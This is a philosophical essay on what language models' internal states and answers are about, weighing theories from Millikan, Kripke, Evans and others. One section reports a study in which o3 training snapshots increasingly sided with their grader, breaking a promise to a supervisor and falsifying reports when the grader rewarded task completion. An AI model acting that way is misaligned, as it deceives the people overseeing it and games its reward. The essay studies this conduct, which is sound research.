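The two groups of judges are an artificial example, but ordinary training data leaves the same question open. Most of what people write about rivers is true, and most of the answers that judges approve of are true as well. A state that tracks the facts, a state that tracks approval and a state that tracks what people tend to write will therefore do about equally well in training. They differ in what counts as a mistake:

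| What the model's answer reflects | If the state is about the facts | If it is about approval | If it is about text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truth that the judges and the corpus both support | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| An error that the judges reward and most pages contradict | Inaccurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| An error that the judges and most pages share | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
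| A truth that the judges mark down and most pages deny | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

Most training examples belong in the top row, where all the verdicts agree, so training mostly doesn't decide between them.

The sceptical readings have defenders, and even Goldstein and Levinstein, who conclude that models do represent the world, acknowledge an obvious reason for doubt: developers train models to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies teleosemantics and finds that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning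 redirects them towards human beliefs. On this account, the states don't represent the world at either stage. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also takes the text reading seriously, as the possibility that models have only "shallow" linguistic contents, but argues that it is a live empirical possibility that they represent worldly things.

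People's beliefs come between the model and the river, but that alone does not establish the approval reading. A pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher ends up with thoughts about uranium, not about the teacher's opinions. Millikan's beaver example provides a better argument. A dive was useful only if there really was danger, whatever the other beavers believed. In preference tuning, a false answer that the judge believes lowers the loss as much as a true one, so the judge's approval is enough for success whatever the facts about the river. By Millikan's own test, approval therefore has a strong claim to be what S is about.

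A defender of the factual reading can answer that this argument looks at only one comparison at a time. Over thousands of comparisons, the truth judges' choices followed the facts because the judges checked them, and the best explanation of why tuning made the model more accurate has to mention those facts. An occasional error by a judge is then like a slap that went unpunished. Whether the factual reading holds depends on whether the explanation should cover a single comparison or the whole run, and I find nothing in the selected-effects theory that settles this.

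Coelho Mollo and Millière think that once people treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. That is reasonable for a frog, since biologists can explain its feeding whether its state means "fly" or "food". It is less convincing for a language model, because a model that tracks approval and a model that tracks facts will give different answers whenever a falsehood sounds better than the truth. Replacing the human judge with an automatic check only changes the rival content from "what people approve of" to "what passes the check". The right content might also be none of these, since Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept.

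### What reinforcement learning selects for

AI researchers have a practical version of this problem. A model that behaves well in training may be doing what its developers want, or it may be doing whatever its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. The behaviour is the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two possibilities by changing what a model has learned about the grader.

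They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer a longer way. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it, so that the copies can't simply imitate an example. If f is the compact style, G the grader and D the opposing party, the measure is

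grader gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f when (G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the opposing party. The researchers included an opposing party because of what happened in early trials, when they used documents in which only EU law favored the compact style. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style on the leadership's behalf.

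The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of the measure on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. The measure usually identified that party, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers then applied the measure to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had undergone reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

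Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. The early snapshot's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second honesty test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

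These results are good evidence that this run selected for sensitivity to what the grader rewards. They come from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the invented documents might have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change. The run was also quite unlike a panel of judges ranking answers for truth. Still, the results count against inferring the function a model's states acquire directly from the norm its developers have in mind. Developers can reward the behaviour they want and get a model that is increasingly guided by the reward. Being guided by the reward could also involve several different motivations. The researchers do not distinguish pursuing approval for its own sake from pursuing it as a means to something else, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes similar motivations that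 are at least as plausible.

The experiment does not show that the late snapshot's states are about approval and not about facts. In one transcript, the model writes that the leadership wants honesty and calls the plan a broken promise, but goes ahead because the tests would otherwise fail. A model that seeks approval in this way needs information about tools, tests and promises as much as an honest one does, just as the person selling boat trips needs to know about the river. The experiment measures which information guides the model's actions when two parties' preferences conflict, but it does not settle what gives any of that information its content.

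It also takes some content for granted. The researchers attribute the gap to beliefs about graders, but a state that was only about *text concerning* graders could produce the same gap. They do cite evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model uses the state, which is the second step of the argument about S, but it doesn't settle whether the state is about graders or about text concerning them.

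The method also could not decide the case of the two groups of judges. It works by finding differences in behaviour, and the two models in that case have identical weights. If both were given the same invented documents under the same settings, they would change in the same way and show the same gap. If their states differ in content, the difference lies entirely in their histories, and no experiment on the models themselves could reveal it.

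## Explaining how a state arose and explaining what it is about

If two models with identical weights can differ in content, then a complete account of how the finished model computes its answers doesn't settle what its states are about. Defenders of grounding accounts conclude more generally that engineers explain how a state arose and what it does, while a theory of content explains what it is for that state to be about something. They think the sceptic has mistaken a good answer to the engineering question for an answer to the question about content.

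### One direction, two questions

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations, D, that usually has a high value when a text concerns uranium. Someone could ask why D exists. With plain gradient descent and a fixed step size η, the final value of each weight is

w_T = w_0 − η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T),

where w_0 is the random starting value and g_t is the slope of the loss for that weight at update t. A weight that starts at 0.10 and meets slopes of −5, −3 and +1 ends at 0.17 if η is 0.01. A complete answer would give this sum for every weight that contributes to D, together with the batches of text that produced the slopes. A more readable answer might be that "uranium" often comes shortly before "enrichment" or "reactor", and that the weights behind D made such words easier to predict.

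One can also ask what makes D about uranium rather than the word "uranium". Suppose D is low for an article about the metal that calls it only "element 92", and high for a spelling lesson that uses the word but has nothing to do with the metal. Both values are correct if D is supposed to register the word, but wrong if it is supposed to register the metal. The sum of slopes is the same either way. Answering the question therefore requires determining which of D's values are errors, and why.

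| | Why does D exist? | In virtue of what is D about uranium and not the word? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of explanation | Causal | Constitutive |
| What a full answer contains | Starting weights, the batches in order, the loss and the optimiser | The facts on which D's content depends, and a general principle that connects such facts with content |
| What would refute it | Someone repeats the training exactly and D does not appear | Two states match in all the facts cited but differ in content |

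### Why a list of conditions is not enough

In *Troubles for Content II*, Greenberg (2014) uses regicide to show how a fact can depend on something other than its causes. A pathologist might completely explain a king's death by naming the poison. Whether the death was a regicide depends partly on social facts, because the victim must be a king, and being a king depends on a person's relations to other people. If the same dose killed a gardener in the same way, the death would not be a regicide.

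The comparison with D is imperfect. The victim's crown need not have affected how the poison worked, whereas on a function-based account, the history that makes D about uranium also produced D. This overlap makes the redescription objection tempting, because an engineer and a philosopher can cite the same updates to answer different questions.

Greenberg also complains that philosophers often list the facts that determine content and stop there. Someone could correctly show that regicide depends on social facts, but the dependence would remain mysterious until they said what regicide is. In general, if being F consists in being G, then a fact P makes something F by making it G. For example, the arrangement of particles in a glass makes the liquid water by making it H₂O. Without identifying G, even a long list of such facts may not explain much. A list of every wrong act, such as torturing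 a cat for fun, wouldn't reveal what wrongness is.

Theories of content face this problem because very different facts can give someone the same concept. A chemist has the concept of uranium through mastering it, while most other people have it through relying on chemists. Greenberg asks what having a concept could be if both are ways of having one. Coelho Mollo and Millière face a similar question, since they think that both preference tuning and pretraining can give a state content about the world. On their view, both kinds of training can give a state the function of carrying information about something, and this function is their candidate for G. Greenberg suggests a more general candidate, that having a concept consists in being answerable to the standards that distinguish it from other concepts. Millikan's theory could then be a version of this idea on which the standards come from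 evolutionary history.

The broad training description may well include every P, but a grounding account could still add the claim that being about uranium consists in being G. That claim doesn't describe another training event, and nobody could infer it from a list of such events. The sceptic may answer that if the claim is true, "D is G" and "D is about uranium" state the same fact. Greenberg counts water's being water and its being H₂O as two facts, but allows that philosophers who think of facts as pieces of the world will count only one. Even if there is only one fact, the identity is informative and helps explain why a certain arrangement of particles is enough for water. People didn't learn that water is H₂O from a definition, whereas the rule for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius follows from how they defined the scales.

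### Warblers and thermostats

Biologists have long distinguished two ways of answering a "why" question. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August, and gave four causes. The proximate causes were that the days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate and that a mass of cold air arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that a bird that eats insects would starve there in winter and that warblers have evolved a genetic constitution that makes them respond to such cues.

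Mayr thought that a full understanding requires both kinds of cause, and that biologists had often quarrelled because one side had proximate causes in mind and the other ultimate ones. For example, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Jacques Loeb objected by citing Gudernatsch's discovery that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, makes it grow legs. This discovery helps explain what triggers the growth, but not why frogs evolved to grow legs.

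Both of Mayr's kinds of explanation are causal, so the sceptic's position differs from Loeb's. In a language model, the prompt and the resulting activations are the proximate causes of an answer, and training is its ultimate cause. Mayr's distinction therefore supports explanations that cite training against someone who thinks that tracing the activations is enough, but it doesn't support a philosopher's claim that the training explanation also leaves something out.

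The line between Mayr's two kinds of cause is not sharp. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) point out that peahens' preferences shape the evolution of peacocks' tails while the tails shape the evolution of the preferences, so a mechanism inside individual birds is also a source of selection. Reinforcement learning contains a similar loop, because training updates the model using its own attempts. Causes at different timescales can therefore affect one another, but most metaphysicians think that grounding runs in only one direction, so D's content could not be among the facts that ground it.

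Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes comes closer to what the defender needs. A triggering cause sets a process off, and a structuring cause explains why the system responds to that trigger in that way. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a thermostat that a friend has connected to the garage door. Heat bends a metal strip, the strip closes a circuit and the door opens. A visitor could have a complete account of this process and still wonder why the thermostat controls the door and not the furnace. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps the friend did it as a joke. The wiring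 would be the same in each case, much as the two groups of judges would produce the same weights.

Dretske applies the idea to a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, C, correlates with the light being on, and during training C comes to cause the paw to move. This happens *because* C indicates the light, since pressing the lever while the light is off brings no food. According to the passage that Lockery and Stich quote, C "thereby" acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

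The word "thereby" combines a causal claim, that C came to control the paw because it carried information about the light, with a constitutive claim, that representing the light consists in having come to control the paw for that reason. A physiologist could accept the causal claim and reject the constitutive one, and only the causal claim is about a structuring cause. The example is also a weaker reply to the idleness version of the objection than it seems. C carried information about the light before the training gave it a function. If C represents the light only once it has that function, its content can't have helped cause the training's result. The defender has shown that information has a causal role here, but still has to find one for content.

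### What a language model is ultimately for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also use the words "proximate" and "ultimate", but they apply them to functions, to distinguish a means from an end. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and it succeeds if it gets the tokens right often enough. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it is tasked with achieving by predicting tokens, such as producing accurate descriptions of the world, and success at these can depend on more than text.

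The word "tasked" is suspect because it suggests that someone assigns the task. If developers or philosophers assign it, D's content depends on their purposes, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière want functions that exist regardless of anyone's interpretation. Their general statement also treats prediction as a means of dealing with the world, while their argument from pretraining, in the same paper, treats prediction as the end. In that argument, Othello-GPT comes to encode the positions on the board because this helps it predict legal moves. If theorists can reverse means and end to suit the argument, the ultimate function starts to look like a description they have chosen.

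The selected-effects theory can avoid this problem, because a function need not be the last in a series of effects. Pumping blood keeps an animal alive only because the blood delivers oxygen, yet pumping is still the heart's function. Similarly, Othello-GPT's states could have the function of tracking the board even though tracking it mattered only because it improved prediction. "Ultimate" would then be a poor name for this function, since the last effect in the series is a low loss.

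A harder problem also arose in the choice between facts, approval and text. D carries information about both the word "uranium" and the metal, and either might explain why D lowered the loss. To justify choosing the metal as D's content, a defender would have to show that tracking the metal produced success that tracking the words alone would not have.

Othello-GPT comes fairly close to meeting this demand. The legal moves depend on the whole arrangement of the board. In work cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière, researchers changed the model's encoding of a tile from "yours" to "mine", and its predictions changed as they should for the altered board. So it is plausible that the encodings persisted because they matched the board. Uranium is a harder case because no fixed rules lead from the metal to the sentences people write, which also depend on the writers' beliefs and habits of speech.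 An ultimate function is a fact about selection if a defender can show that tracking the world affected the loss. Otherwise, the term may describe only what the developers hoped for.

### Identical weights, different histories

To show how much depends on history, Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt an old thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. In their version, Swamp LLM, engineers pretrain and then post-train one model as usual. A second model has not been trained on any data, but its random starting weights happen to match the trained model's exactly. The second model therefore also contains D and answers every question as the first does.

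A random draw produced D in this second model, and that fully explains why D exists. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, D is still not about uranium in this model. Nothing connects the model causally with the metal, and no process selected D for anything, so there is no objective basis for counting some of D's values as successes and others as failures. People who read the model's answers can still give them a meaning.

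A chemistry student would learn just as much from the swamp model as from the trained one, and some readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory. The thought experiment illustrates a consequence of the theory and is not independent evidence for it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière soften the verdict by saying that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the swamp model functions that involve the world. But suppose engineers fine-tune it only on questions about rivers, and the updates leave D alone. D would then survive because nothing disturbed it, not because it did anything useful. It seems the model would have to acquire its functions one state at a time, so for a while it might have states about the Seine but none about uranium.

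In their second case, Lucky Pre-Training, the duplicate does have a history, but only of pretraining. By an extraordinary coincidence, it ends up with the weights that the original model reached after pretraining *and* preference tuning. Its states can be about the world only if pretraining alone can give them such a function, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it sometimes can. If a state in the original model owes its content to preference tuning, the matching state in the duplicate lacks that content, even though the two networks are identical and every prompt has the same effect on both.

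On this theory, these cases show that models with the same finished weights can differ in content. The sceptic can accept this but reply that a model's training history is itself an engineering fact. The swamp model's log would contain no updates, and the lucky model's log would stop before preference tuning. Even the narrow training description therefore distinguishes each duplicate from the normally trained model. It could not distinguish the real travel guides from the random ones, or one group of judges from the other, so the duplicates are a weaker reply to the redescription objection than those earlier cases.

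They still bring out a claim that no log contains. An engineer could test the swamp model on a chemistry exam, mark its answers against a textbook and report an accuracy of, say, 90%. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that figure, but they have to say that the standard behind it belongs to the engineer and the textbook, whereas the trained model's states have their own standard. The log records that one model has a history and the other doesn't, but we need a theory to conclude from this that only the trained model can make mistakes of its own.

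### How a system comes to represent anything

So far, the defender has divided the work between engineers, who explain where a state came from, and philosophers, who explain its content. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that existing theories don't explain how a system that represents nothing first becomes one that represents something, which Wu calls representation genesis. Teleosemantics, for example, explains what fixes a state's content in a system already organised to produce and use such states, but it doesn't explain representation genesis.

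Wu distinguishes representation from two less demanding notions, natural information and statistical encoding. Smoke carries natural information about fire because the two occur together. A network's vectors are statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data. For Wu's purposes, a state represents only if it stands for some target, the system's operations depend on what the state is about, and the state can be wrong by a standard that belongs to the system's own organisation. Training produces statistical encodings, but Wu leaves open whether it also produces representations.

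A teleosemantic theorist might say that representations arose when selection preserved states that guided behaviour well. Wu agrees that selection itself presupposes no representation, but argues that a state can guide behaviour in the relevant sense only in a system already organised to use its states for what they are about. Explaining representation by this kind of selection would therefore be like explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication. The same problem arises if the theorist tries to explain the origin of that organisation, so Wu concludes that the theory keeps postponing the explanation.

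This argument depends on what "use" means. A network with random weights already passes its activations on to later layers, and training strengthens whichever connections lower the loss. Dretske's rat starts with a brain in which C could come to move the paw. A theorist can describe all of this as cause and effect, and bring in content only once a connection has persisted because of the information it carries. No earlier representation seems necessary. Wu would ask why a state with that history should *count* as a representation, but that is the constitutive question again, so much of the problem of genesis depends on how it is answered. Wu, who criticizes the theories that try to answer the constitutive question, also holds that even a complete history of how representing systems arose would leave open what representation is, which supports the distinction between the two questions.

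Wu illustrates the argument with studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when familiar patterns of words no longer pointed to the right answer. Those studies are a poor guide to current models, but the argument doesn't rely on them.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026), a follow-up by the same author, grants that a system's states have content and asks what that implies about the system's abilities. In its example, two systems hold the same map of six places and use the same search procedure, so they give the same answers to every question about connections and routes. Both then receive reports on which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different network. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one. The two may even have acquired the first map by the same kind of learning, if one of them later lost the ability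 to learn. Knowing how a state arose and what it is about therefore doesn't settle what a system can now do. Wu adds that inferring a present ability from a historical function requires a separate argument connecting the two. A defender who traces D's content to its training would need such an argument before claiming that the content shows what the model can do.

### A separate question may have a thin answer

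Causal and constitutive explanations are distinct, so even if engineers can explain completely how D arose, it doesn't follow that nothing remains to explain about what D is about. This defeats the simplest form of the restatement objection, on which the training description already contains the answer. But the constitutive question could be distinct from the causal one and still have no interesting answer. What makes a stone jade is a different question from how the stone formed, yet Greenberg uses jade as an example of something with no single nature, because two different materials go by that name. Content might likewise have one basis in people, another in beavers and a third in language models. It might also be basic, so that nobody can say fully what it consists in, as may be true of obligation.

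Paul Horwich goes further and denies that meaning has any general nature. As Greenberg describes the view, each word means what it does because of one basic fact about its use, which explains all its other uses, but no general rule leads from facts about use to meanings. Greenberg objects that this does not explain why every word gets its meaning in the same sort of way. A sceptic might be content to leave that unexplained. The answer to the constitutive question about D would then be a particular fact about how the model uses D, the answer for another direction would be a different fact, and philosophers would have no general theory to find.

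Egan gives a reason to expect little from the distinction even if one accepts it. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan wrote that none of the available informational and teleological theories is enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content that people assume mental representations have. If that is right, the facts about D's history and use may not settle whether D is about the metal or the word, and the choice would have to depend on the interests of whoever is describing the model. To show that the answer is more substantial than this, a defender needs a principle that determines what D is about in both the spelling lesson and the article on element 92, without relying on anyone's purpose in describing the model.

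## One training history, several verdicts about content

Philosophers have proposed several principles for determining what a model's words or states are about, and the principles conflict. To compare them, suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Poland and it correctly answers, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". All sides accept the same broad description of the model's training. The corpus included thousands of pages by people who had lived in Warsaw, visited it or read about it, and pretraining lowered the next-token loss on those pages. In preference tuning, the judges checked answers against an atlas. The model has no camera, microphone or body.

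### A name passed from speaker to speaker

On Kripke's theory of names, a name gets its referent when someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, and later speakers pick the name up from earlier ones. Koch illustrates this in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* with Martha, who has lived in isolation and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who says he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but when she asks who Obama is, she is still asking about him. Likewise, a model's errors about Warsaw would not stop its word "Warsaw" from referring to the city.

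Kripke also required that people who pick up a name intend to use it as the earlier speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so cannot have this intention. Koch's key premise is that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that something else can do the same. Pretraining does this for a model, because engineers designed it to make the model use words as the corpus does. "Warsaw" in the answer therefore refers to Warsaw. Koch leaves open whether the *model* refers to anything, since what a word refers to and what a speaker means to talk about can differ.

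But the corpus also contains pages about Warsaw, Indiana. A person's intention ties a use of the name to one chain, whereas pretraining connects the model to all of them. Koch could reply that the words "capital of Poland" fit only one of the chains. That works for this answer, but it uses the surrounding text to select the chain, where Kripke relied on the speaker's intention, and it may not help with "Warsaw is a pleasant city".

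Gareth Evans, a critic of Kripke's theory, thought a name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with a person or thing. Producers deal with the person or thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers only store it and use the name, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer because it has stored the information that goes with the name. As evidence, Grindrod cites studies in which pretrained models could correctly classify names as those of people, places or organisations. On this account too, "Warsaw" refers to the city, but only because other people keep the practice going.

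Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which practice an ambiguous name belongs to. Grindrod drops this requirement and points to Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can settle the matter. If the user replies "How far is that from Kraków?", then on this proposal the name referred to the Polish city all along. The proposal helps less when the user reads one ambiguous sentence and never replies.

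### Copies, new sentences and new names

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory of language, on which words have functions much as the beaver's slap does. Speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in the same way, because both benefit. A statement's function is to produce a true belief, which it does by corresponding to a state of affairs. Each new use gets its function from this history, whatever the speaker has in mind. Grindrod's key premise is that the model's sentences belong to the same history, because the functions of words help explain where they occur in the corpus, and the model learned to use them from where they occur.

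Grindrod denies this of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone, because the model's analysis of the text is too shallow to capture why people use a word. But people's reasons for using "Warsaw" also help explain the word counts in a bigram model, so it seems to differ from a large language model only in degree. Grindrod also doubts that training gives a model's internal states the functions that the function-based account requires. Someone could therefore accept Millikan's approach and hold that the model's sentence is about Warsaw even though none of its internal states are.

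Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with machines that clearly have no intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, his name on the copy still refers to him. They call this kind of meaning derivative because it depends on what some person meant. The sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" must occur many times in a model's training corpus, so when the model gives that answer, its words could have meaning in the same way a photocopy's do.

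A sentence that nobody has written before needs a longer explanation. Suppose a program picks words from the corpus at random and happens to produce a sentence about Warsaw. Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would keep its meaning but the sentence would have none, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. A language model differs because it is sensitive to whether someone could understand its training text by the conventions of English. If engineers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. This sensitivity makes the borrowed words a meaningful sentence, which can be true or false.

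New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped run the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the corpus used it for him, so the model had nothing to copy. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which human intentions might supply the reference, and find a problem with each:

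- The people who gave feedback in training might supply it, but models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough too.
- The developers might supply it, but they could have built the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences.
- The user might supply it, but a random process could have generated the same prompt.
- The reader might supply it, but then a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before rain would be using an English word.

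They conclude that such names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They have in mind interpretationism, the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. This view does not require consciousness. They also have some sympathy for instead denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Neither choice affects "Warsaw", which the model did get from the corpus.

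Ambiguous sentences may be a bigger problem for their account of ordinary output. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be understood in two ways, so sensitivity to intelligibility doesn't determine whether a copy of it is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

### The case that the model said nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the same sentence to argue that intentions are indispensable. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally interpret her as saying that a baseball bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita nevertheless said something false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her audience naturally interpreted her differently.

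Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and people could interpret them in infinitely many ways, so a speaker must intend to use one set of conventions. For example, whether "There is something in the boot" concerns a car or footwear depends on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English. Speakers can have this intention implicitly, without being able to put it into words. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions, because training taught them only to predict tokens. On their view, the answer about Warsaw has no literal meaning, although a user can gain knowledge from it.

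One of their arguments is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the vector that enters the network but not of later ones, because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. As Grindrod notes, this lets a model distinguish a river bank from a financial one. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two uses of "bat".

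Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that having a different state is not enough to have an intention. But on their own account, a speaker's implicit intention consists in the way her concepts explain what she says. If a state that is active only in texts about the animal leads the model to produce "bat", they need to show that the state isn't a concept of the animal. That requires a theory of what gives internal states their content, so their argument can't replace such a theory.

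### Content on loan from people

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions. On one route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. If P_human is the set of propositions that an ideally placed reader could get from reliable texts, and P_AI the set that a user gets from the model, the output is sound when

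P_AI ⊆ P_human,

which means that every proposition in P_AI is also in P_human. The answer "Warsaw" passes this test. An answer that named both Warsaw and Kraków as today's capital would fail it, because one of its two propositions has no support in the texts.

In this scheme, the user interprets the model's output as a proposition. The corpus is meaningful because its authors connected "Warsaw" to the city through perception and action, and because they are answerable to other people for what they assert. The model has learned only that people write sentences like theirs. It benefits from their work, but Floridi and colleagues insist that "inheritance is not possession", so the sentence it produces has a meaning that the model doesn't supply.

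Floridi and colleagues' key premise is that a system must establish its own connection to the world. Yet they allow that reliable documents can connect people to a city, and someone who learns about Warsaw from an encyclopaedia hasn't experienced it either. So they need to explain why documents connect a reader, but not a model, to Warsaw. Their best answer is that readers take part in a practice of giving reasons and being held to account. This may be right, but the comparison of the two routes doesn't establish it, because it assumes from the start that the user does the interpreting. They also maintain that a robot with sensors only processes representations, but a critic could respond that a brain only processes signals from the eyes and ears.

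Cojocariu (2026) reaches a similar verdict by arguing that training selects for linguistic adequacy, and that this selection is linked to the world through human raters. In the Warsaw example, the judges looked at the atlas, and the model only learned to produce sentences they approved of. The obvious reply is that a pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher also relies on someone else for a link to the world. Anyone who rejects this reply would have to explain why such a link is enough for the pupil but not for the model.

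### Two structures that nearly match

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams applies a theory on which a set of internal states can represent things by being related to each other in the same pattern as those things, as distances on a map follow the same pattern as distances between towns. In a language model, the step from the vector for "Poland" to the vector for "Warsaw" might match the step from "France" to "Paris". The pattern of these steps would then correspond to the relation between countries and their capitals.

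Such correspondences are easy to find, and most of them mean nothing. Williams therefore requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the internal pattern, and that its success depend on how well the pattern fits the thing represented. He cites an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues took a vector that a network used to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the network was processing other countries. It led to "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that the network is sensitive to the pattern. But the word "Warsaw" is related to "Poland" in the corpus much as the city is to the country, so the pattern might be useful because it fits the relation between the words or because it fits the relation between the places.

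Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. The model would still answer "Warsaw". That answer would succeed if the task were to continue text as people do, but fail if the task were to name the capital. Williams thinks the history of training determines the task. Pretraining favoured probable continuations, but the judges favoured true answers, so the model in the example has a task that involves truth. Whether its *states* are about capitals further depends on which of the two relations explains its success. A critic could object that the judges' approval changed the weights and the truth did not, which is the earlier problem of choosing between facts and approval.

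The table applies each account to the same answer.

| Account | Verdict on "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" | Facts that decide it | Does preference tuning matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch, after Kripke | "Warsaw" refers to the city | Chains of use that lead into the corpus; the design of pretraining | No |
| Grindrod, after Evans | "Warsaw" refers to the city, and the model is only a consumer of the name | People's dealings with Warsaw; the information the model has stored | No |
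| Grindrod, after Millikan | The sentence has content | Why people kept using these words; how the model learned from that use | No |
| Lederman and Mahowald | The sentence has derivative meaning | What people meant in the corpus; the model's sensitivity to intelligibility | No |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The sentence has no literal meaning | Training taught the model only to predict tokens, so it has no suitable intentions | No |
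| Floridi and colleagues | The sentence has a meaning that comes from people and that the user assigns | The authors' contact with the world; the model's lack of any | No |
| Cojocariu | The link to Warsaw is borrowed from the raters | What training selected for; what the raters responded to | Yes |
| Williams | The model's states are about capitals if its success depends on matching them | What training rewarded; which relation the model exploits | Yes |

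### What the disagreement establishes

Some of these verdicts are compatible, such as Williams's and Koch's, because Williams discusses internal states and Koch discusses words. Floridi and colleagues are close to Lederman and Mahowald, since both groups trace the sentence's meaning to people. They would still disagree about an answer that the model writes to a file nobody opens. For Lederman and Mahowald, the answer has a meaning, as an unread photocopy does, whereas on Floridi and colleagues' account no one has yet assigned it a proposition.

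The clearest conflict is between Koch on one side and Hattiangadi and Schoubye on the other. Both sides hold that the model has no communicative intentions. They can also both accept that a chain of uses leads from the city through the corpus to the answer, and that pretraining makes the model use words as people do. Yet Koch concludes that "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the sentence means nothing. Neither conclusion follows from the shared facts alone, so each side adds a principle. Koch's is that continuity of use is enough for reference once something secures that continuity, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's is that only an intention can attach a word to a convention.

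This counts against the restatement version of the redescription objection, because two accurate restatements of the same facts can't contradict each other. But it doesn't show that the training history leaves the content of the answer open. Two mathematicians can accept the same axioms and disagree about whether a statement follows from them, even though the axioms settle it. In the same way, the history may completely determine what the answer means, and one side may have the wrong principle. The argument from disagreement supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can infer the content from the history without some such principle.

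### Whether the dispute is only about words

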